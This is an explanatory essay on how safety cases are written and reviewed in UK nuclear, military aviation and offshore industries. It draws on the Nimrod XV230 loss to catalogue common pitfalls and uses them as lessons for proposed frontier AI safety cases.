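# How safety cases are reviewed in nuclear power, aviation and other regulated industries, and what frontier AI can take from it

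## What a safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case is an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Organisations that run nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, usually before a major decision such as whether to build something, license it or put it into service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process in three steps: the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers then receive it. Sometimes one body, typically a regulator, both reviews and decides. More recently, developers and governments have become interested in using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level available.

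### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has to explain why the evidence is good enough to believe that. A folder of test results or a completed checklist of good practice is not a safety case, because it records what the developer did without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Safety cases*, a guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines the parts of a safety case. ONR licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. Claims are assertions that the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety, and so for its safety case) can show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR gives the example that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Arguments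 are the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence. Evidence is the underlying facts, such as engineering calculations, experimental results, operating experience and data on human performance. The scope sets out what the case covers, for how long, under which assumptions and up to which boundaries. Many authors call the conditions of use the "context".

A fairly mundane example comes from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates every aircraft on the UK military register, in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. An "air system" is an aircraft, crewed or remotely piloted, together with the ground equipment vital to its safe operation. One thread of the argument runs from the top claim down to the paperwork:

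- The air system is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment.
- This holds if the air system is safe to operate and if the people in charge of it are operating it safely.
- They are operating it safely only if, among other things, the aircrew are competent.
- The aircrew are competent because they are qualified, because they have flown recently enough to be "current", and because someone periodically assesses them.
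- They are current because, before every flight, the authorisation process includes a check of each person's actual flying record against a written minimum.
- The evidence is the orders that set the minimum, the squadron's tool for tracking currency, records showing that enough serviceable aircraft were available for practice, and the aircrew's logbooks.

A logbook proves something only while people keep it up to date, so MAA extends the chain with proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month. A reviewer who discovers that the monthly checks have lapsed can follow the chain back up and see which claims have lost support. Given the same logbooks without the argument, the reviewer would have a hard time telling whether the lapse mattered.

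Much of this thinking comes from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly observed that people tend to pile up evidence and neglect the argument, so the reader has to guess how the two connect. The MAA repeats this point to its own authors. Kelly also holds that any argument that a system is safe has to say what the system is for and where it will operate. For example, an aircraft that is safe enough for daytime transport may need extra crew training to be safe enough at night with night-vision equipment.

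The safety case is the whole argument with all its supporting material, which can be enormous for a complicated system. The safety case report summarises the case at one point in time and refers to the rest of the material. Reviewers usually read the report first and can easily end up reviewing only that. ONR tells its inspectors to judge adequacy on the available information, wherever the dutyholder has put it.

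Some authors draw the argument as a diagram. The two best-known notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). GSN sets out goals, strategies and evidence as a tree of linked boxes. In CAE, "argument" means the specific justification linking a claim to its evidence. Neither ONR nor MAA requires a notation, and MAA drew its own worked example in PowerPoint.

### Rules, goals and the burden of argument

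Under prescriptive rules, the regulator decides how each hazard must be controlled and writes that into the rules. British workplace safety law worked largely this way until 1974, and MAA describes the result as piecemeal, with separate regulations for each industry, technology or activity that law-makers wrote in reaction to accidents. Prescriptive rules are public and mostly clear-cut, so an inspector can check whether a company has followed them, and outsiders can check whether the inspector is doing the job. But regulators never had the resources to keep the rules up to date with the technology, and a company that has satisfied every rule has little reason to look for hazards the rules miss.

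Goal-setting regulation specifies the result and leaves the method open. Compliance therefore can't be proved by following a prescribed method, and somebody has to explain why the chosen measures achieve the goal. That job falls to the dutyholder, which creates the risk, carries the legal duty and generally knows the system better than the regulator does. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, likened a safety case to a case in law. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) notes one difference, which is that the system isn't presumed safe and the case has to prove that it is.

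The reviewer must judge whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the top one, whether the evidence supports each of them, and whether the assumptions are reasonable. If the dutyholder chose its own safety objectives, the reviewer must also judge whether they are sensible. Under the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a dutyholder may submit a case that takes an unfamiliar approach, and the inspector must then decide on its merits whether it reaches an equivalent level of safety. Inspectors read a sample of the material in proportion to the risk, taking account of novelty, uncertainty and what they know of the dutyholder's past performance.

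Two competent reviewers could read the same case and disagree. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for frontier AI, accept that subjective review will sometimes let inadequate cases pass and leaves room for undue favours. Published review guidance is best understood as an attempt to constrain reviewers' judgement without going back to prescriptive rules.

The goal in most UK safety law is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 use slightly different wording, requiring employers to protect their employees and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR treats the two phrases as the same test in its assessments. A dutyholder meets the test by reducing risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, so a measure that costs only a little more than its benefit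 is still required.

Many industries apply ALARP between two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, risk below the lower one needs no further reduction, and in between the dutyholder must take every reasonably practicable measure. UK military aviation requires risk to be both ALARP and tolerable. Under either approach, reviewers have to examine the measures the dutyholder considered and rejected as well as those in place. How strictly to apply ALARP is still unsettled. The UK government has issued nine principles to guide its use in nuclear regulation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*.

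### Where the approach came from

Nuclear power was the first industry to require safety cases, under the licensing regime set up by the UK's Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Nobody may install or operate certain kinds of nuclear installation without a licence, and the regulator may attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now attaches a standard set of 36 conditions (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026). Three are most relevant here: condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, condition 14 covers the arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 covers their periodic review.

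For everyone else the change began in 1970, when the government appointed Lord Robens to lead a review of its whole approach to workplace safety. The resulting 1974 Act replaced detailed solutions with general goals and extended protection to people outside the workplace whom the work might harm. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them to manage safety and show that they complied.

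On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen chaired the public inquiry, and his recommendations led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. In a passage that MAA quotes, he called a safety case "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The regulator also reads it, as part of a continuing dialogue, but is not its main audience.

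In practice, safety cases have kept drifting away from this. In June 2026, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a reset of how the industry develops safety cases, ONR merged two of its guides into one shorter text. ONR said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted to help dutyholders turn their safety cases back into practical documents for running a site, rather than documents produced mainly to satisfy a regulatory process.

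### Who reviews, and what binds them

Several groups may review a safety case before anyone acts on it. Colleagues of the people who wrote it can check it internally. Independent assessors can examine it next; they did not write the case, and the organisation protects them from pressure to approve it. A regulator's inspectors may then assess it. An organisation that both creates a risk and regulates it has to arrange this separation internally. The UK Ministry of Defence normally does both for military flying, so it keeps its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), organisationally distinct from the people who prepare the safety argument.

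Each kind of reader has its own guidance, with some overlap. The MAA's manual is chiefly for authors, the organizations that have to establish and maintain a case. An annex provides an assurance framework to help internal and independent reviewers. ONR's principles and its guide on safety cases are for the regulator's inspectors. The Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) is also for the regulator's inspectors and gives authorities a systematic way to assess a case for changing an operational service. Authors read the inspectors' guidance too, to find out what the inspectors will look for. ONR accepts this use but warns that its principles are not sufficient on their own as a design or operating standard.

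Very little of this guidance is binding. A nuclear operator's binding obligations are in the legislation and the licence conditions. ONR writes most of its principles with "should", and keeps "must" for a short list of fundamental principles that closely follow legal and international obligations. A dutyholder may depart from the "should" principles if it can show an equivalent result. Inspectors choose which principles apply to each case, and ONR asks them to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying every principle. In military aviation, MAA's *RA1205*, a Regulatory Article, obliges those responsible to have a robust safety case for every air system on the military register or destined for it, while the manual that explains how to build one is guidance.

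| Document | Issuer | Current issue | Intended reader | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Assessment Principles | ONR | 2014 edition, revision 1 (2020); 2026 edition in draft | ONR inspectors | Mostly no |
| Safety Cases (TAG-001) | ONR | Issue 1, June 2026 | ONR inspectors | No |
| RA 1205, Air System Safety Cases | MAA | Issue 8 | Those accountable for military air systems | Yes |
| Manual of Air System Safety Cases | MAA | Issue 3 | Organisations that write and maintain the cases | No |
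| Assessment of Change Safety Cases (CAP 1801) | CAA | Issue 1.1, June 2021 | Authorities assessing changes to operational services | No |

Some of these texts are about to change. ONR opened a consultation on the new principles in July 2026, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The MAA has scheduled its article and manual for routine review in the 2026/27 financial year, according to *The Military Aviation Authority's Programme of Work for Regulations* (2026).

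### How the question reached AI

In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that frontier AI suits goal-setting regulation better than detailed rules, because nobody knows with much confidence exactly which precautions would make a system safe, the technology changes faster than rules can, and the companies hold most of the expertise. A handful of well-resourced developers could also afford to write the cases. British regulators moved away from prescription in the 1970s for much the same reasons.

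The paper acknowledges that the argument demands a lot of the reviewer. Drawing on other industries, it says that safety cases fail without a capable review body, because errors and confirmation bias go uncorrected, and that review will probably be even more subjective for a technology as new as frontier AI. One remedy it suggests is review guidelines, which could make review more efficient and better at catching common faults in how people write, use and review safety cases. It cites as precedents ONR's guidance for nuclear power, the MAA's for military aviation, a 2009 guide from the European Railway Agency, and a 2023 text from the standards body UL, whose standard UL 4600 covers automated vehicles. The suggestion takes up two sentences and doesn't explain how a reviewer would use such guidelines on a frontier AI system.

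## The Nimrod safety case and the lists of common pitfalls

Many of the warnings in British review guidance come from the safety case for one aircraft, the RAF's Nimrod. BAE Systems wrote the case for the Ministry of Defence (MOD), and the work was complete by 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss. His report, the Nimrod Review (October 2009), examined the safety case at length and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

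### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that had served the RAF since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire just after refuelling in mid-air. The crew headed for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded before they reached it. FlightGlobal reported that the crew did not at first realise how serious the fire was, because the aircraft had too little fire-warning equipment. They could not have fought the fire anyway. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that it was in a part of the aircraft that they could not get into and that had no fire protection.

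That part was the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near the joint between the starboard wing and the fuselage. It contained fuel pipes and the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where escaped fuel could pool. Insulation covered much of the duct, but according to an MOD notice on Wired-Gov (2007), the military Board of Inquiry thought that fuel had probably reached the hot pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

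The source of the fuel is less certain. The Board thought a leaking pipe coupling and an overflow from a valve on another tank during refuelling were equally likely. Haddon-Cave had further evidence and thought the overflow more likely. The MAA points out that, if he was right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the duct worked as designed, the crew flew correctly and the maintenance was in order. Searching for faulty parts would not have prevented such an accident. Someone had to study the design and notice that fuel from one place could reach heat in another, which is the kind of work a safety case is meant to make people do.

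### What the safety case got wrong

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to Review figures quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. All the organisations involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway", so they treated the job as writing down what they already knew.

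According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system reduced the danger from a fire in the bay, but the bay had no such system. The MAA thinks this error could also make readers think less carefully about how a fire might start, because they would believe a strong last barrier was in place.

The Nimrod safety case also wrongly stated that the cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. Crews used it routinely throughout the flight because it supplied an extra air-conditioning system. This ignition source was therefore hot when the aircraft refuelled, although by the case's account it should have been cold. Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the mistake, and the MAA takes it as a sign that no operators had helped to write the case.

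The Nimrod safety case also relied on insulation to keep the surface of the hot-air ducting cooler than the air inside. It failed to record that the insulation had gaps, was missing from some stretches of ducting and was in poor condition in some areas.

The safety case omitted the overflow route. Fuel expelled from the valve, which sat just forward of the bay, could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling and that fuel on the outer skin re-entered the aircraft further aft.

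Finally, BAE's baseline reports left 40% of the hazards open (unresolved) and over 30% unclassified. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct itself, was among them, according to the Review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces.

A reviewer at a desk could have found the last of these faults by counting entries in the hazard log, the running record of hazards and the measures against them. The false statements about the fire system, the duct and the insulation were harder to catch because they were clear, relevant and plausible. A reviewer would have needed to check the drawings, talk to aircrew or look inside the bay.

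### The fuel-leak figure

The safety case also put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, called this "improbable" and gave in-service data as the basis. Anyone with access to maintenance records could have checked that figure. The Review found that the fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and that by 2006 there was a leak every fortnight among operational aircraft.

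How wrong the estimate was depends on what the million hours refer to. If they are hours flown by an aircraft, with all its couplings taken together, then 30 leaks in a year at the estimated rate would require more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night, since a year has 8,760 hours. The RAF had 18 Nimrods in 2008, according to *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (2008), a notice from Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that represented the bereaved families.

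A more charitable interpretation applies the rate to each coupling separately. SPE counts over 400 couplings per aircraft, which raises the predicted rate to one leak in about 2,500 flying hours. SPE also reports that fuel leaks in service rose from 0.5 per 1,000 flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. If the rate in 2006 was the same as in 2000, one leak a fortnight implies that the fleet flew roughly 7,400 hours a year. That is about 400 hours per aircraft, which is plausible but only an estimate.

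| | Leaks per 1,000 flying hours | Leaks per year at 7,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case, rate per aircraft | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Safety case, rate per coupling (400 couplings) | 0.4 | 3 |
| Service record, 1980 rate | 0.5 | 4 |
| Service record, 2000 rate | 3.5 | 26 |

The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 9 on the more favourable reading and about 3,500 on the other. The gap is somewhat smaller if the recorded rate includes leaks from tanks as well as couplings. The per-coupling prediction is close to the 1980 record, so on that reading the figure might have been about right for a fairly young fleet, but the safety case applied it to the same fleet a quarter of a century later.

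Each aircraft had nine couplings in the bay with the duct. If 26 leaks a year were spread evenly across all the couplings, a coupling in that bay would leak somewhere in the fleet about every 20 months, which is far more often than "improbable" implies. A reviewer could have found the problem without this arithmetic by asking the maintainers how many leaks they had repaired in the past year.

### How the case got through review

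BAE Systems wrote the safety case for its customer, the MOD's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave blamed all three. He found that BAE had misled the other two at handover meetings in 2004. The Independent quotes his finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard" and offered only vague recommendations for "further work".

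According to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, the customer's project team did not check BAE's work or follow its own safety management plan. It also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The team signed off the work, then settled the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

The team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". As Army Technology reported, he said that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have triggered further action.

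The reviewers had one more chance in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still being prepared. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* calls the rupture a missed "wake up call". According to Human Factors 101, the people responsible treated the earlier incidents as one-offs, and nobody considered what the rupture on XV227 meant for the safety case.

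Some of the explanation lies well outside the safety case. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009), describes an independent team that in 1998 reported understaffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands in the Nimrod force. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The MOD's logistics organisation then had to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan kept the old aircraft busy. The MOD also removed a tier of senior oversight above Baber, who told the inquiry he had felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber's team but did not excuse them.

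*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, written by a campaigner, disputes that history. It argues that evidence given to the inquiry traced the failures to a supply policy of 1987, long before the cuts. The disagreement matters more for deciding who was to blame than for reviewers, because on either account a reader of the safety case alone would have learned very little about the pressures on the people signing it.

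### Three lists of pitfalls

Haddon-Cave then listed twelve shortcomings that he considered common to safety cases. He said none of these criticisms was new or specific to the military. He recommended as compulsory reading "Are Safety Cases Working?", a short article from January 2008 by the York safety researcher Tim Kelly, which describes seven traps. British defence guidance also attributes a list of eight problems to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety.

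All three lists come from experience and judgement. None of them records how often each fault occurs, so a reviewer can use them as prompts but can't infer from them that most safety cases are bad. The Office for Nuclear Regulation seems to have become more careful on this point. Its 2022 guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, introduced the twelve shortcomings as common to safety cases. The June 2026 guide that replaced it describes them as common to *poor* safety cases like the Nimrod's.

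The older ONR guide also warns inspectors that persistent problems in a safety case usually point to problems in how the organisation produces its cases, and says they should make sure the dutyholder deals with those too. Getting one overlong report shortened achieves little if the same consultants will write the next one under the same contract. The table therefore sorts the 27 entries by the cause that seems most important, although several could reasonably go elsewhere.

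| Cause | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps | HSE's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance only; disproportionate cost | Apologetic safety case; document-centric view; prescriptive safety cases | |
| Authorship | Routine outsourcing; lack of operator input | | Too little involvement of senior management; unclear ownership |
| Content | Bureaucratic length; obscure language; wood-for-the-trees; archaeology; ignoring age | | Major hazards never identified; weak on human factors; weak on software |
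| Reasoning | Self-fulfilling prophecies | Approximation to the truth; illusion of pictures | Assertion in place of argument; unjustified or implicit assumptions; poor treatment of uncertain data |
| Upkeep | Not living documents | Safety case shelf-ware | |
| Review | Audits of process over substance | Imbalance of skills | |

### Purpose and authorship

Haddon-Cave found that safety cases written only to comply with a rule follow the same mechanical format each time and tend to reach the answer that the customer or designer wants. Secretaries at consultancy firms wrote some of them. Others cost far more than the risk or modification could justify.

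The document-centric view, which Kelly considers the biggest trap, is a version of the same problem. People come to think the aim is to produce a document, and they feel reassured once it exists. The MAA adds that a safety case report can exist without a safety case behind it. In Kelly's "prescriptive" trap, writers work through a standard clause by clause, or reuse the structure of an earlier case that the regulator accepted, and force the new system into it.

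Another pitfall is starting the safety case after the design is finished. If the writers then discover anything alarming, the only options are an expensive redesign, restrictions on how people may use the system, or excuses. Kelly calls a case built on excuses "apologetic". Its writers typically admit that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explain why that is fine.

A reviewer can see some of this in the text. The headings may follow the clauses of a standard, whole paragraphs may apply equally well to any other system, and the first issue of the safety case may be dated after the final design. To find out whether the case ever changed anything, the reviewer needs the design records, or an engineer who can name a modification made because of the safety analysis. If a four-year effort produced no such change, the system may have been very good to begin with, but the reviewer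 has reason to be suspicious.

The first fault of authorship is outsourcing. Haddon-Cave described project teams that paid large sums to consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and in some cases might never have seen one. The people who knew the aircraft best had no part in the work, and operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, did not even know that the original safety case existed. HSE's complaints about unclear ownership and absent senior managers are related, since contracting out the writing makes it easy for everyone inside the organisation to assume that someone else understands the result.

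A reviewer can see from the title page and signatures who wrote and approved the case, and the references may show whether its authors interviewed operators. But a list of contributors doesn't prove that anyone listened to them. A better test is to go through the passages about operators' and maintainers' work with a few of the people who do it. This would probably have exposed the duct error within minutes.

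### Content and reasoning

Excessive length is the easiest fault to notice. Haddon-Cave said that authors write long reports to justify their invoices and to impress readers with the sheer bulk. Obscure language keeps readers who might object from following the case. Authors also give trivial hazards the same space and treatment as catastrophic ones, which hides the main dangers. Haddon-Cave called this the wood-for-the-trees problem.

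Some safety cases for old equipment amount to archaeology, reassembling design and compliance documents from decades earlier. They describe the aircraft as it was designed and overlook wear, repairs and deterioration. Signs of this problem include a bibliography in which nearly everything is 30 years old and a chapter on fuel leaks that mentions no recent ones.

Reviewers can also spot weak treatment of human factors by reading the documents. The Ministry of Defence's leaflet *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) warns against relying too heavily on controls other than engineering, such as procedures and protective equipment. It recommends the bow-tie diagram, which sets out the causes of an event on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers in between. A reviewer can then quickly see where the only barrier is a person following an instruction.

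If the people preparing a safety case miss a hazard, the text won't mention it. An experienced reviewer may notice the gap by comparing the case with those for similar systems, and incident reports may reveal it. Otherwise someone has to go through the real system zone by zone and ask what could flow, leak, fall or heat up there, and what is next to it. If the team preparing the Nimrod safety case had done this properly, they would have had a good chance of seeing that the valve was just ahead of a bay containing a hot duct.

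Faults of reasoning are the easiest kind for a careful reader to find from the document alone. One is the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the people writing the safety case set out to show that the system is safe and collect whatever supports this, without seriously asking what might make it unsafe. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) was still warning against "paper safety" and recommended calling these documents "Risk Cases", to put the risk at the centre. ONR and the MAA both still use "safety case". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* sets out his six principles for these documents, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

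Kelly's "approximation to the truth" is a subtler pitfall. An author claims that all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations and cites the hazard log as evidence. A hurried reader accepts the claim because it is simple and the reference is real. But the log may contain hundreds of separate judgements, some of them weak, and the safety case has replaced the arguments for them with a single claim. Anyone who opened the Nimrod's log would have seen that such a claim was false. HSE's complaint about assertion in place of argument covers the cruder version, in which the author cites no evidence.

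ONR's 2022 guide repeats an observation from the Review that some charts in Goal Structuring Notation were several yards long and covered a whole wall. Kelly worries that colour, links and size give authors and reviewers unearned confidence. A reviewer can guard against this by writing out one branch of the diagram in ordinary sentences and checking whether the lower claims are enough to support the higher one.

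Reviewers need to track assumptions through the text. ONR describes cases in which an author assumes early on, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later chapters then treat this as established. A patient reader can find this by searching the text. With numbers, a reviewer can see on the page that an estimate lacks a range, a source or a stated unit, as with a leak rate that might be per coupling or per aircraft. Checking whether the estimate is right requires the operating records.

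### Upkeep and review

A safety case that was sound when approved can be wrong two years later. Haddon-Cave complained of cases that "languish on shelves" instead of helping people keep track of hazards. The Nimrod case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE's Chadderton site, far from the people flying the aircraft. Kelly calls this shelf-ware. The MAA's practical objection is that an accepted case holds only while people operate the system according to the procedures and mitigations written in it, which they can hardly do if they never see it.

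The MOD's leaflet lists poor maintenance and review of the safety argument as a separate pitfall. It recommends that reviewers re-examine the tools and techniques behind a risk assessment as well as its results, and that they carry out fresh analysis. Updating the old entries every year will not reveal hazards that the original method missed.

When reviewing the documents, a reviewer can start by comparing the safety case's revision history with a list of incidents and modifications to see which ones led to an amendment. For the Nimrod, the rupture on XV227 should have led to one. On site, the reviewer can ask a supervisor to find the part of the case that covers the current job, and ask an engineer which trends the organisation monitors. Haddon-Cave found that the MOD had not monitored the trend in fuel leaks, so even a careful reader of the case would have had no warning that its leak estimate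 was going out of date.

The faults of review concern what reviewers examine and whether they can challenge it. Haddon-Cave thought that audits tend to examine process rather than substance. He drew on evidence given to Lord Cullen by Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, who had seen auditors "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Holden suspected that some lacked the skill to do more. Others believed their job was only to check compliance with the accepted safety case, so they seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

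Kelly similarly argues that organisations accept that writing a safety case takes training but tend to forget that criticising one does too. If the writers are much more skilled than the reviewers, a weak case can pass because no reviewer knows what to challenge. ONR has since turned many of these faults into warning signs for its inspectors, though its reset of June 2026 suggests that the faults persist despite the published lists.

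A later reviewer can learn something from the record of the earlier review. It is a bad sign if the comments deal only with formatting and missing references, or if a long case went through without any substantive change. A reviewer reading the Nimrod paperwork would also have had reason to ask who the independent safety adviser was and when the project team had appointed one. But minutes and signatures can't establish whether the reviewers understood the system, had visited it, or felt free to refuse to sign off. To find that out, someone has to talk to them and ask what they checked for themselves.

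## Running a review from the first reading to the decision

Before a seriously hazardous nuclear activity can start in Britain, its safety case goes to peer reviewers, independent assessors and a safety committee, and then possibly to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR sometimes saves time by starting to read before the dutyholder has finished its own reviews, but it must base its final assessment on the version the dutyholder has approved.

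### Deciding how much review a case needs

The dutyholder first has to decide how much internal review the case should get. *LC 14*, ONR's guide for inspecting compliance with licence condition 14, says each dutyholder should sort its safety documents into categories by importance to safety. The category determines how much peer review a document gets, whether independent assessors examine it and whether it goes to the safety committee.

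The category has to reflect the potential hazard, including the harm that could follow if the work were planned or carried out badly. It should not reflect the estimated risk, because a low estimate could then reduce the scrutiny a case receives. Suppose engineers want to replace a valve in a cooling system and calculate that the new valve will almost never fail. If that calculation set the category, the case would get a light review, and possibly nobody independent would check the calculation. Something similar seems to have happened with the Nimrod, where an explosion was judged "improbable" before it happened.

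Grading can still go wrong if someone splits a large change into small ones that each fall into a low category. ONR asks inspectors to check that the dutyholder tracks how each new or revised case affects all its other relevant cases, which should expose some of these splits.

### The dutyholder's own reviews

Peer reviewers check that the authors have identified the hazards properly, made assumptions that meet accepted criteria, and used recognised methods to work out the consequences. This is the best chance to catch missing hazards and unsupported assumptions, while the authors can still change the design easily. But colleagues tend to share beliefs. If everyone in the department thinks the plant is "safe anyway", a peer reviewer may check every calculation carefully and never question that belief.

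Cases in the higher categories may therefore also need an independent nuclear safety assessment. The assessors must be independent of both the group that wrote the case and the group that will operate the plant. Part of their job is to catch self-fulfilling prophecies, since they have no reason to want the case approved.

Reviewers' objections need to reach someone with the power to act on them. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) says that the people who provide independent challenge should report directly to the most senior safety director, have access to the board through that director, and be able to advise managers to halt an activity. ONR also suggests a "letter of safety concern", to which managers must reply formally, giving their reasons if they decide to do nothing.

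The same guide separates challenge from advice. A safety adviser helps a manager get the work right and may have a stake in it. A challenger asks the manager to justify a decision and should have had no part in developing it. I expect the two roles to overlap fairly often, because authors benefit from consulting reviewers early, and a reviewer who has suggested half the design is no longer independent of it. One remedy is to let advisers help with the drafts and have different people do the independent assessment.

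The nuclear safety committee considers the higher-category cases after these reviews. Licence condition 13 requires the committee to have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the dutyholder's operation. Five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on these committees, members should take a broad view that covers staffing, outsourcing, safety culture and lessons from accidents elsewhere. This means they can notice problems that no single safety case would reveal, such as a workforce shrinking across a series of individually reasonable changes.

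The committee only advises. ONR does not want it to endorse or approve cases, because executive decisions belong to senior management. The committee can still call a submission inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. If the dutyholder intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. The dutyholder must also send ONR a full record of every meeting within 14 days, which makes it difficult to overrule the committee without ONR knowing.

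The duty to report rejected advice has a gap. ONR counts a comment as "advice" only if ignoring it could have a significant adverse effect on nuclear safety or break a licence condition. Other points go into the minutes, and the dutyholder may reject them without notifying ONR. The rejection of a serious objection could therefore go unreported if the committee recorded the objection as a point for consideration, although an inspector who read the minutes carefully might notice.

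Committees can also satisfy the rules without doing much good. ONR warns that checking compliance with condition 13 will not necessarily show whether a committee is effective. Inspectors may sit in on a meeting as observers, which is sensible because minutes can show that an independent member attended but not whether anyone listened to them.

### Who counts as independent

ONR defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. It bars the committee's independent members from benefiting financially from the dutyholder, except through their committee fees, so employees, directors, contractors and consultants do not count as independent. A retired employee can join but cannot be the only independent member. Someone whose firm works for the dutyholder counts as independent only if effective internal barriers separate that person from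 the work.

UK military aviation has a more open arrangement, in which the Military Aviation Authority looks for evidence of independent assurance when it decides whether to endorse a case but does not prescribe who should provide it. The Authority's manual, which is all guidance, suggests an independent safety adviser, a safety centre, or a safety case manager from another branch of the armed forces, among others. The reviewer should be someone who "is not unduly influenced by commercial, peer or rank / status pressures".

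The nuclear test is easier to check, because an inspector can ask for a contract or an employment record. Finding out whether a squadron leader felt free to contradict a group captain takes a frank conversation. But the military wording covers pressures that a financial test misses, since a reviewer with no money at stake may still give way to an old friend or a senior officer. ONR deals with these pressures elsewhere, by asking whether staff who challenge decisions have enough standing to be heard and whether the organisation welcomes challenge.

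Independent reviewers also tend to know less about what they are reviewing. The people who know a plant best usually work there, and an outsider may not know what to ask. ONR wants independent reviewers to know enough to challenge the reasoning. Several reviews help because the peer reviewer can contribute detailed knowledge, while later reviewers are more independent. This fails if each reviewer relies on another to do the hard checking.

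ONR's inspectors are independent of the dutyholder by design and have legal powers. They also see many sites, so they may know of better practice that the dutyholder has not come across. They still face pressure, mostly about time. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), written by a principal inspector at ONR, covers the regulator's assessment from the first reading to the rating. It allows a dutyholder's deadlines to affect which case ONR takes first, but not the scope or depth of the assessment.

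That rule is hard to keep when a submission arrives late. If a dutyholder sends in a complicated case a few weeks before the planned start, the inspector must either hold up an expensive project or review the case badly. By then the design is probably fixed, which encourages the "apologetic" kind of safety case. Inspectors who examine a dutyholder's arrangements under condition 14 therefore check that its project programmes leave ONR enough time for review. The Military Aviation Authority recommends regular contact from the early phases of development, while safety can still influence the design.

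### Before reading the submission

Before starting an assessment, an inspector should know why ONR wants it, what it covers and whether they are competent to do it. The purpose is often to inform a decision on whether to permit an activity, and the inspector's conclusions must be relevant to that decision. Specialist contractors can help assess technical questions outside ONR's expertise, but they cannot make regulatory decisions.

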